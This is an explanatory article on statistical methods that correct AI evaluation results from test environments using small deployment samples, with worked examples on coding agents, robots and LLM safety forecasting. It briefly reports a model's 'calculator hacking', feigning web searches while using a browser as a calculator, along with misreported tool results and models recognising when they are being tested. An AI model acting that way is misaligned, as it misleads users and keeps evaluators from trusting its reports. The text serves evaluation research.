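# Correcting Test-Environment Evaluation Results with Small Samples of Deployment Data

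## What is being corrected and what can cause the gap

Developers evaluate most AI systems and robots in a test environment before deploying them. This may be a physics simulator, a software sandbox, a replay of recorded traffic or a suite of automatically scored tasks. Trials there take few resources, so a developer can run thousands. Deployment trials, meaning real use or real-world trials that the evaluator accepts as representative of it, take staff time and equipment and can do damage, so evaluators have few of them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics studies base their success rates on roughly 20 to 40 real trials.

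Success rates in testing and deployment often differ. Researchers in statistics, robotics, automated driving and language model evaluation have developed methods that use a small sample of deployment outcomes to correct an average computed mostly from test results. These methods correct the estimate but leave the system and the simulator unchanged. How well they work depends on why the two settings differ, because an evaluator needs different data to detect each cause.

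### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a company sells a coding agent, a language model that edits a customer's software on request. The company's test suite is 80% routine tasks and 20% hard ones, and the agent completes 90% of the routine tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Customers' tasks are half routine and half hard, and the agent also does somewhat worse on each kind than it does in the tests.

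| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test suite | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Success in the test environment | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of deployment | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| True success in deployment | 85% | 35% | 60% |

The overall figures are weighted averages: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, and 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 35 = 60. The company knows the first two rows. It wants to know the 60% in the last row but cannot observe it directly.

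Some notation will help. A case is one task with its starting conditions, here a customer's request together with the code as it stood at that moment. Y is the score of a case in deployment and F its score in the test environment, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Y(x) and F(x) are the average scores over all cases of kind x, where x is "routine" or "hard". The shares p_dep(x) and p_test(x) describe the task mix, the distribution of cases on each side. The target is then

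θ = Σ p_dep(x) · Y(x)

where Σ means adding up over the kinds of task. Badithela and colleagues define their target for robots the same way, as the mean of Y over a stated distribution of objects, lighting, positions and so on. Agents add a complication, since the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore average twice, first over the agent's possible outputs on one task and then over the tasks that users bring.

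### Task mix and response

The gap between 82% and 60% has two parts, and a little algebra separates them. Consider the success rate the agent would have in the test environment if the suite had the customers' task mix. That rate is Σ p_dep(x) · F(x), or 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%. Adding it to the difference between target and test average, and subtracting it again, gives

θ − test average = Σ (p_dep(x) − p_test(x)) · F(x) + Σ p_dep(x) · (Y(x) − F(x))

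The first sum is (0.5 − 0.8) × 90 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 50 = −12 points, and it measures the effect of having too few hard tasks in the suite. The second is 0.5 × (85 − 90) + 0.5 × (35 − 50) = −10 points, and it measures how much worse the agent does in deployment on the same kinds of task. Together they make up the 22-point gap.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a version of this accounting in 1955 for questions such as how much of a difference in death rates between two populations comes from their age distributions. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula, which weights each part by the average of the two populations instead of using one as the reference. On the invented figures, her weights give 13.5 points for task mix and 8.5 for response. Measuring the mix effect with deployment success rates gives 15 and 7. The total stays at 22, but 3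 of those points arise jointly, because the agent's success rate drops most on the hard tasks, which the suite also undercounts, and each convention assigns those 3 points differently. The 12-and-10 split is the convenient one for correcting estimates because its response part averages over the deployment mix, which an evaluator gets by sampling real cases at random.

Machine learning researchers usually call the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses these names and starts from the same split.

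The parts of the gap can have opposite signs. If the customers brought only routine tasks, the agent would succeed on 85% of them, 3 points above its test score. The easier mix would add 8 points and the worse response would subtract 5. The company might conclude that its suite slightly underestimated the agent, even though the agent did worse in deployment on every kind of task. So a close match between two overall averages is weak evidence that a test environment is faithful.

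In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took the openings of users' conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and used the rate of bad responses to forecast the rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they could separate two sources of forecast error. They regenerated responses to GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the result with the original forecast to measure the effect of changes in what users were asking. They then compared the regenerated responses with the real ones to measure the effect of differences between the test environment and production. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases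 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error seems to have come from the test environment. They estimate that with a perfect test environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### What produces each part

There is good evidence that test suites for coding agents have the wrong task mix. In the usual benchmarks, the agent has to produce a patch that resolves a written issue. In the logs collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), real users most often wanted to understand existing code, and most sessions ran over several turns. Copying the mix from another set of public logs may not help much, since *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) reports that public collections of such sessions do not represent one another.

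Differences in response have more varied causes. In robotics, Badithela and colleagues list lighting, object textures, friction and the physics of contact as things a simulator can get wrong. *LLM4LLM* (2026) gives a software example, in which an agent optimised one layer of an image-processing network. The new code was much faster when tested alone but made the whole program slower when used in the full network. The isolated test included the time taken to fetch the layer's inputs from memory. In the full network, the preceding layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the fast cache. The original code was therefore already faster in deployment than in the isolated test.

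A system may also respond differently because it can tell that it is being evaluated, an ability known as test recognition. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to sort transcripts into evaluations and ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional test suites as evaluations, against 5.38% of production conversations. This shows that transcripts contain cues a model can use to recognize a test, but not that a given system acts on them. If it does, the effect falls in the second sum.

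Whether a gap counts as a difference in task mix or in response depends on what the evaluator records about each case. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% contained a problem statement and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the problems in two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, were that sparse. They then rewrote 381 benchmark problems in the sparse style, without changing the underlying tasks or tests, and ran seven models on both versions. Success rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and by between 4.0 and 8.0 points for individual models. An evaluator who records only the underlying bug or feature would count this drop as a difference in response, while one who also records how much information the request contains would count it as a difference in task mix, because the benchmark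 has too few sparse requests. The second evaluator is better off because request texts are plentiful and scored deployment cases are scarce.

The split also requires both sides to contain every kind of task. If customers send tasks of a kind that the suite lacks, F(x) is undefined for them and neither sum can be computed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compare responses only over cases common to both sides and add two terms for the move from each side's mix to those shared cases. In their motivating example, a model that predicts employment is trained on data from West Virginia and is 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia data cannot measure any part of the drop that comes from demographic groups absent in West Virginia. They suggest surveying those groups in Maryland.

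### Errors in the scores

The third source of the gap is scoring error. So far Y and F have stood for correct verdicts on whether the agent succeeded, but in practice they come from unit tests, human reviewers, language-model graders or incident logs, all of which are sometimes wrong.

The evaluation organisation METR measured one such error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing who or what had written them. The benchmark's automatic grader gave a success rate 24.2 points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. This figure is adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. Without that adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.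 The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be a different size for current agents. A maintainer's hypothetical decision on an old issue is also an imperfect measure of success.

Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes unit tests in the original SWE-bench that were so specific they could reject correct fixes, and others that could fail solely because of the operating system or Python version.

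Deployment records can also be unreliable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public data on automated driving in the United States. The federal crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can concern the same crash, and they lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. An evaluator who takes Y from records like these may be correcting towards the wrong number.

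### Bias and sampling error

An estimate can miss its target because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repeated samples and the target. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the estimate.

Suppose the company checks 60 randomly drawn deployment cases and finds 36 successes. The estimate is 60% and has no bias. For a success rate s from n independent cases, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/60) = 0.063, or 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. That percentage is the procedure's coverage. The usual approximation is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives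 48% to 72%. This interval is too wide for the company to tell whether the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks or 70%. Halving the width would take four times as many cases.

If the agent succeeds on 1,640 of 2,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/2000), about 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 80.3% to 83.7%. This is a good interval for the agent's success rate in the test environment, but even its lower end is 20 points above the success rate in deployment. The standard error formula has no term for bias, so more test cases would only narrow the interval around 82%.

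The mean squared error, a common measure of total error, is the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root is 22 points for the 2,000 test cases and 6.3 points for the 60 deployment cases. By this measure, five randomly drawn deployment cases would do about as well as all 2,000 test cases.

The test results are still useful because they can be correlated with deployment results. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here, it measures whether the cases that succeed in the test environment tend to be those that succeed in deployment. The table does not determine its value. Over the deployment mix, the correlation between Y and F is about 0.22 if they are related only through whether a task is routine or hard. It is about 0.80, the highest value these success rates allow, if every case that succeeds in deployment also succeeds in the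 test. The higher the correlation, the more of the chance variation in a small deployment sample the test results can account for.

High correlation does not imply low bias. A simulator that overstated every score by 10 points would have a correlation of 1 with deployment and a bias of 10 points. In robotics, Badithela and colleagues accept the growing evidence that simulated and real performance correlate well in aggregate, but they hold that simulation results alone cannot support rigorous claims about real performance.

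### Which data can reveal which part

To learn about the difference in response, the company can score the same cases in both deployment and the test environment, from corresponding starting states. If it draws these matched pairs at random from deployment, the average of Y − F estimates the second sum, −10 points. Several correction methods add this average, called the rectifier, to the test results.

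The task mix can be corrected without scoring the agent's work in deployment, by counting how many customer requests in a large sample are hard and reweighting the test results to match. Each case's importance weight is how common that kind of case is in deployment divided by how common it is in the test suite. The share of hard tasks is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way with 60 requests, and by about 2 with 2,000.

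Reweighting alone would lower the estimate from 82% to 70%. Stopping there relies on the shared-response assumption, that cases with the same recorded features have the same expected score in test and deployment. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that this assumes away the second part of the shift. It also argues that the size of an observed shift in features can help predict the unobserved one, but that prediction still needs information from outside the unscored cases. Applying only the rectifier of −10 points to the raw test average is also incomplete, since the resulting 72% still includes the 12 points due to task mix.

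Matched pairs also pick up scoring errors that differ between test and deployment, but the resulting gap also includes real differences in the agent's behaviour. To separate the two, an evaluator needs to have both scorers grade the same outputs, as METR did with its patches.

None of this reveals an error common to both scorers. Suppose the company's grader wrongly passes an extra 5 of every 100 attempts in both settings. The test average becomes 87% and the deployment average 65%. The gap is still 22 points, the matched pairs still average −10, and the full correction gives 65%, which is 5 points too high. Williams and colleagues have this limitation by design, since they apply one fixed set of graders before and after release and describe their rates as outputs of those graders, which are validated but possibly imperfect. An evaluator can detect such an error only by getting more reliable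 verdicts on at least some of the deployment cases, and can correct for it with enough of those verdicts.

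## Choosing the target and drawing the deployment sample

Before the company scores any deployment cases, it has to define what the 60% measures by choosing the population (whose requests count), the period, the unit (what counts as one case) and the outcome (what counts as success). Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the scores can raise or lower the average just by changing the definitions.

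The unit to average over is easy to overlook, but it can change the result. Suppose the invented company has ten customers. The largest sends half of all requests, and 70% of its requests are hard. For each of the other nine, 30% are hard. At the success rates in the table above, the agent completes 50% of the largest customer's requests and 70% of everyone else's. Its success rate is 60% averaged over requests but 68% averaged over customers, because the largest customer's weight falls from one half to one tenth. The average over requests suits a forecast of total workload, and the average over customers suits a forecast of what a typical customer will experience.

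In OpenAI's forecasting study, Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, so a long conversation was more likely to enter the sample than a short one. They graded only the response to each sampled turn, so their rates describe responses, not conversations or users. They registered the misbehaviour categories, the scoring rule and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release for GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the release, but recorded the revision before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The choice of window mattered because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its replacement. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation.

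### Random selection and sample size

Suppose the company relies on customer ratings instead of sampling. The agent has handled 10,000 requests, 6,000 of them successfully, and customers rate 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Of the resulting 1,800 ratings, 600 are positive, so the apparent success rate is 33%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 36%. The true rate is 60%, and as with the 2,000 test cases, collecting more ratings would not bring the estimate closer to it. A random sample of 60 requests gives a much wider interval, but estimates from such samples centre on the true rate.

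Missing scores can bring the same problem back into a random sample. Suppose the company draws 60 cases, cannot score 12, and finds 30 successes among the other 48. The success rate among the scored cases is 62.5%, but the rate for all 60 could be anything from 50% to 70%. Drawing replacements until there are 60 scores does not help if the hard cases are also difficult to score, because the replacements that get scores will also be cases that could be scored.

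### What filters do to an estimate

A random sample can represent only the list the evaluator draws it from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Privacy rules and technical limits often keep part of the population of interest off this list.

The main study by Williams and colleagues covers ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which developers build the models into their own products. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their processing software could not handle. About 1.3 million conversations from four deployments remained, and the researchers describe their rates as most representative of this "filtered slice". The rate of misreported tool results in that slice, for example, may not hold for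 a business customer who uploads contracts, because the sample excludes both such customers and file uploads. A separate experiment in the study used about 120,000 Codex sessions, but these came only from OpenAI's own employees and only from sessions whose full code state was available, so neither dataset gives a rate for outside customers of the coding agent.

The invented example shows how large the effect can be. If the largest customer forbids the company to read its logs, the frame contains only the other nine, and random samples from it centre on 70%. The overall rate is

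θ = (share covered × rate among covered) + (share excluded × rate among excluded)

or 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60%. Without any information on the excluded half, the company can only say that θ lies between 35% and 85%, even if it knows the 70% exactly. Had the filter removed 4% of requests, the range would be 4 points wide. An evaluator should therefore report the share of traffic that each filter removes along with the estimate. Even a few scored cases from the excluded customer would tell the company more than another thousand from the rest.

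Outsiders usually have to use a frame that someone else collected for another purpose. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access. These forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic.

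### Uniform and stratified samples

In a uniform sample, every case in the frame has the same chance of selection. This is the simplest design, and the plain average needs no weights. Its drawback is that the number of hard cases varies by chance. If half the cases in the frame are hard, the company could easily get 24 or 36 hard cases in a sample of 60.

A stratified sample removes that source of variation. The company sorts the requests into groups, or strata, draws a fixed number at random from each, and weights each group's success rate by its share of deployment. It can sort by anything it knows before scoring, such as difficulty, customer or programming language. With 30 routine and 30 hard cases the standard error is

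√(0.5² × 0.85 × 0.15/30 + 0.5² × 0.35 × 0.65/30) = 0.054

or 5.4 points, which a uniform sample would need about 81 cases to match. Shifting a few cases towards the hard group, where outcomes vary more, improves this by less than a tenth of a point. Stratifying pays off when success rates differ a lot between groups. If routine and hard tasks had the same success rate, it would gain nothing.

The company may want extra hard cases for other reasons, such as finding bugs. With 15 routine and 45 hard cases, the raw success rate would average 47.5%. Weighting each group by its deployment share brings the estimate back to 60%, with a standard error of 5.8 points.

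### Weights for oversampled cases

The same correction works when selection probabilities vary from case to case or change as results come in. Let P(x) be the probability of a case under the deployment distribution and Q(x) the probability with which the evaluator actually draws it. The inverse-probability estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · Yᵢ

so a case that the evaluator drew at twice its natural rate counts half. If three quarters of the company's draws are hard, each hard case gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and each routine case a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. The expected estimate is 0.75 × 2/3 × 35 + 0.25 × 2 × 85 = 60%.

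*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses these weights for a related problem, deciding when a developer has tested enough that the next session is unlikely to bring a new kind of failure. The sampling distribution may change at every step and depend on earlier results, but the ratio P/Q must be known and stay below a fixed bound B. An evaluator who chooses Q knows this ratio, but it is generally unknown when beta testers volunteer, because nobody knows how likely each kind of user was to sign up.

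A bound is necessary because a few large weights can dominate the estimate. If the company drew routine cases only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 50. More than half of all samples of 60 would contain no routine case and give an estimate of about 18%, while a single routine success would add 83 points. The estimates would still average 60% over many repetitions, but the company would have only one sample. Li and colleagues suggest drawing a share 1/B of the cases from the deployment distribution and the rest in any way, so that Q never falls below P/B. With B = 2, the company would draw half its cases from ordinary traffic and could take the other half entirely from hard requests. Hard requests would then make up 75% of the sample, as in the example.

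Even bounded weights can make an estimate less precise. With 60 independent draws, 75% of them hard, the weighted success rate has a standard error of 10.1 points, compared with 6.3 for a uniform sample. If the company weights the failures instead and subtracts the result from 100%, the standard error falls to 5.9, because most failures are hard cases with small weights, while most successes in deployment are routine cases with large ones. Oversampling reduces the error only when it favours the cases that contribute most to the quantity the evaluator is adding up.

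### Active testing

Active testing automates that choice. The evaluator starts with a pool of K unscored cases and a model that predicts the system's loss on each, where the loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. At each step, the evaluator picks a case at random, giving higher probability to cases with a larger predicted loss. The evaluator then obtains the case's true score and may update the predictions.

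Because the evaluator never picks the same case twice, the weights are slightly different from P/Q. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build on an existing estimator that gives the m-th of n scored cases the weight

vₘ = 1 + [(K − n)/(K − m)] · [1/((K − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the evaluator picked that case from those still left. Under uniform selection every weight is 1. If the company scores 60 cases from a pool of 2,000, a first case that was twice as likely as average to come up gets a weight of about 0.51, and one that was half as likely gets 1.97. The weighted average of the losses is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the pool, whatever the quality of the predictions. Good predictions reduce its variance, and bad ones can raise it above that of uniform sampling.

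The prediction-powered version also uses a cheap substitute score for every case in the pool. For the company this could be the result in the test environment or a language model's verdict. If ℓₘ is the true loss, gₘ the loss according to the substitute, and ḡ the average of the substitute losses over the whole pool, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ vₘ · [ℓₘ − λ(gₘ − ḡ)]

The term gₘ − ḡ averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it leaves the target unchanged. It serves as a control variate, an easily obtained, correlated measurement that reduces part of the chance variation. The constant λ sets how much the estimate relies on this term, and λ = 0 gives ordinary active testing. The selection rule now favors cases where the substitute is likely to be wrong, because those are the most useful to score. The evaluator also mixes in some uniform sampling so that no remaining case has a negligible chance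 of selection.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared the methods on four tables of numerical data and two image-classification sets, with up to 500 scored cases and 1,000 repetitions. Their method had a lower median squared error than both uniform sampling and ordinary active testing in nearly every comparison. On the image sets, uniform sampling beat ordinary active testing, probably because the model predicted the losses poorly. None of the experiments involved agents or robots. The confidence intervals rest on large-sample theory, so they offer little assurance for a sample of 60. The methods also estimate the average over the pool, so if the pool leaves out the largest customer, the estimate will cover only the remaining 70%.

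### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Some failures matter even at rates far below anything a sample of 60 can measure. Suppose the company worries that the agent might delete a customer's data, and it finds no such case among 60 random ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

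p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

So the agent could be deleting data in nearly one in 20 requests. When none of n cases includes a deletion, the limit is about 3/n. One deletion among the 60 cases would raise the limit to 7.7%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 cases without a deletion, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

Williams and colleagues did the corresponding calculation for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They had about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could hope to find any with a rate above 0.00286%, or about 20 occurrences in the sample. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%).

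For such cases they suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose the agent can delete data only when a request gives it access to a database, and 1% of requests do. Sixty cases from that group without a failure limit the failure rate to 4.9% within the group and 0.05% over all requests. This is a hundredfold improvement, but it holds only if the agent cannot delete data any other way.

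Bounding the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet takes far more data. When Li and colleagues ran their procedure on SWE-chat's logs of real coding sessions, it needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary confidence interval, stopping at a favourable moment would reduce the coverage. But the bound ignores severity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

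### Correcting for grader error

All of this assumes that the scores are right. For an automatic grader, two error rates describe how often they are. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. If θ is the true success rate, the grader will on average report

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

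Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the company's grader passes 65% of deployment cases and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. Then θ = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. Out of 100 cases, the grader passes 57 of the 60 successes and 8 of the 40 failures.

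Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader with fixed error rates overstates low success rates and understates high ones. This grader overstates rates below 80% and understates rates above it. It would report the agent's 82% in the test environment as 81.5%, and the 22-point gap between test and deployment would shrink to 16.5 points. So using the same grader in test and deployment does not make its errors cancel.

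The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and the formula requires it to be above 0. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the same condition as a true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

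[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

where p is the observed rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The last two terms of the numerator reflect that the company has to estimate q₁ and q₀ itself, from m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures that people have checked.

Suppose people have checked 100 cases and found 60 successes and 40 failures. If the grader scores 60 other deployment cases, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 9.2 points. If the 100 human-checked cases are a random sample of deployment, the company would do better to use those verdicts alone, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. If the grader scores 2,000 deployment cases instead of 60, the corrected estimate's standard error falls to 4.3 points. The formula is therefore most useful when automatic grading of deployment outputs is cheap and the grader is fairly accurate.

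When a behaviour is very rare, even a grader with a small error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about 100 false reports per 100,000 responses, nearly three times the actual rate of calculator hacking under GPT-5.4.

### Why error rates may not carry over

The grader's sensitivity and specificity are often easiest to measure on the test suite, where correct answers may already be available. Lee and colleagues argue that their correction stays valid when the cases used to measure the grader differ from those it later scores. This holds when the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. A change in the proportion of correct outputs then does not invalidate the correction, because the error rates are measured separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

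Graders miss some wrong answers more often than others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same language-model graders judge answers from two models. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In biology, applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The experiment varied the model and not the setting, and both models are small, but it shows that error rates can depend on which model wrote the answer. Deployment outputs may differ from test outputs at least as much as two models' answers to the same question differ from each other.

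Suppose the company measures a specificity of 0.80 on its suite, but the true specificity on customers' code is 0.65 because failures there are subtler. The grader would then pass 71% of deployment cases, and the correction would turn this into 68%, which is 8 points too high. The lower specificity adds 6 points to the pass rate, and dividing by J increases that error to 8.

There are concrete reasons to expect such a change for coding agents. A suite's hidden unit tests do not exist for a customer's new request, so the company needs another grader in deployment. OpenAI also notes that tests from old code contributions can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This strictness lowers sensitivity on the suite but not in deployment, where those tests are not used.

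METR's study of maintainers shows how much the grader's errors can vary within one benchmark. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that the success rate was higher under the automatic grader than under the maintainers by 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and their maintainers took part after METR emailed them. A different set of volunteers could have produced a noticeably different average. The maintainers rejected some patches that did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others that worked but fell short of the project's standards. An evaluator who cares only about working code would not count passing the second group as a grader error.

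The study's design also limits how the formula could use its numbers. In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed the automatic grader, and METR counted the rest as failures. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for one issue. METR had not selected those 31 at random. The main result is that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. That share can change independently of specificity, which is the share of truly incorrect patches that the grader fails. With the invented grader's error rates held constant, 96% of its passes on routine tasks would be correct but only 72% on hard ones, because the agent fails more often on hard tasks.

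To measure both error rates for deployment, the company has to check a random sample of deployment outputs that includes both passes and failures. Li and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, which doesn't rely on fixed error rates. A cheap grader labels every session, a more reliable one audits a random sample, and the differences between their labels are used to correct the total. Every true failure must have some chance of being audited, so auditing only the sessions that the cheap grader flags isn't enough. On the SWE-chat logs, where a language model's labels were treated as the truth, this method needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045, but it had to process 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

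## Matching test cases to deployment cases

To form matched pairs, the evaluator needs a rule, g, for copying deployment cases into the test environment. The copy of deployment case x is g(x), and F is the system's score on that copy. Badithela and colleagues use this setup in SureSim, their method for combining simulated and real robot trials. Their x is a physical scene with its objects, lighting and robot position, and g(x) is a model of that scene in a physics simulator. For the invented company, x is a customer's request together with the code at the time of the request. A close copy would reproduce everything in this table.

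| | Deployment case | Test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The customer's code when the request arrived, including unsaved work | The same files and installed packages |
| Instructions | The request, earlier messages and the company's standing instructions | The same text in the same order |
| Tools | Terminal, code search, database access | The same tools, permissions and time limits, with the usual failures |
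| System version | The model, settings and surrounding software in use that day | The same release and settings |
| Randomness | One run with its own random choices | The same random choices if the software allows it, otherwise several runs |
| Scoring rule | A verdict on the finished work | The same rule for the same kind of output |

The company will not manage all of this for every case, but imperfect copies are tolerable as long as it makes them all by the same rule.

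### Valid pairs from a poor simulator

Suppose the company draws all its cases at random from deployment, copies each one with g, runs the agent on every copy, and gets deployment scores for a random subset. It then adds the rectifier to the average of the test-only cases. Writing E for the expected value, the result is on average

(E[Y] − E[F]) + E[F] = E[Y]

The simulator score F drops out, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, even if it returns random numbers. The validity theorem of Badithela and colleagues likewise does not require the simulator to be accurate, though it does assume independent draws from the deployment distribution and one fixed mapping. But errors in the deployment score Y do not cancel, so Y has to reflect the system version and the outcome that the company wants to know about.

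The matched-state assumption behind the use of pairs therefore has two parts. First, both runs in a pair must start from corresponding states. Otherwise, the pairs are less informative, and the rectifier mixes errors in the copies with real differences in how the agent responds. Second, the same rule must have produced the test-only cases and the test copies in the pairs. Otherwise, the two E[F] terms differ and the estimate is biased.

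The cost of poor copies shows up in the variance of the differences:

Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2 · Cov(Y, F)

Cov is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Over the deployment mix, the variance of Y is 0.24 and that of F is 0.21. If every case that succeeds in deployment also succeeds in the test, the covariance is 0.18, and the rectifier has a standard error of 3.9 points with 60 pairs. If the copies preserve only whether a task is routine or hard, the covariance is 0.05 and the standard error is 7.6 points. The company would be better off ignoring those copies, because the 60 deployment scores alone would give a standard error of 6.3 points.

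Changing the copies after seeing the scores does more damage. In the favourable case, a typical sample of 60 pairs contains 36 successes in both settings, 18 failures in both, and 6 cases that the agent passed in the test but failed in deployment. The rectifier is −6/60, or −10 points, which lowers the test-only average from 70% to 60%. If an engineer examines the 6 disagreements, decides that 4 of the copies were faulty, and reworks those 4 until the agent fails on them too, the rectifier shrinks to −2/60 and the estimate rises to 66.7%. The standard error falls from 3.9 to about 2.3 points, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is less accurate.

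The engineer may be right about all four copies, but the test-only cases contain the same kinds of fault, and nobody has reworked those. Discarding the four pairs as bad matches would have much the same effect as reworking them. The company should use separate pilot cases to improve its rule, then freeze the rule before drawing the pairs. It can exclude cases whose starting state nobody can reconstruct, provided it decides this before seeing any scores. The estimate will then cover only the remaining cases.

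### Copying a robot's surroundings

Badithela and colleagues tested two robot policies, programs that turn camera images into arm movements, on picking up an object and putting it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, generated a 3D model of each from a single image, and scaled the models to the objects' real sizes. They aligned the simulated robot's base with the real one by hand, copied the calibration of both cameras, and used the same control frequency. They gave the simulated table the real table's texture and used a 3D scan for the background.

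One of the policies generates its movements from random noise, so two runs from the same scene can differ. The researchers therefore gave the real and simulated runs the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. They also placed the simulated object at 20 positions within a 2-by-2-centimetre square around its real position and averaged the scores.

Averaging helps because small unintended changes, such as in the light or the placement of an object, can change the result of a real trial. Even a perfect simulator therefore cannot predict a single trial. If the company's agent had an 85% chance of success on every routine task and a 35% chance on every hard one, a simulator with exactly those chances, run once per case, would have a correlation of only 0.26 with deployment. Averaging many runs of each copy removes the simulator's part of the noise and needs no extra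 deployment trials. If the copies preserve only the type of task, and the agent's chance of success in the test is the same for all tasks of a type, averaging would reduce the rectifier's standard error from 7.6 points to 5.5, slightly below that of the deployment scores alone.

The three robot experiments show how far the matching worked.

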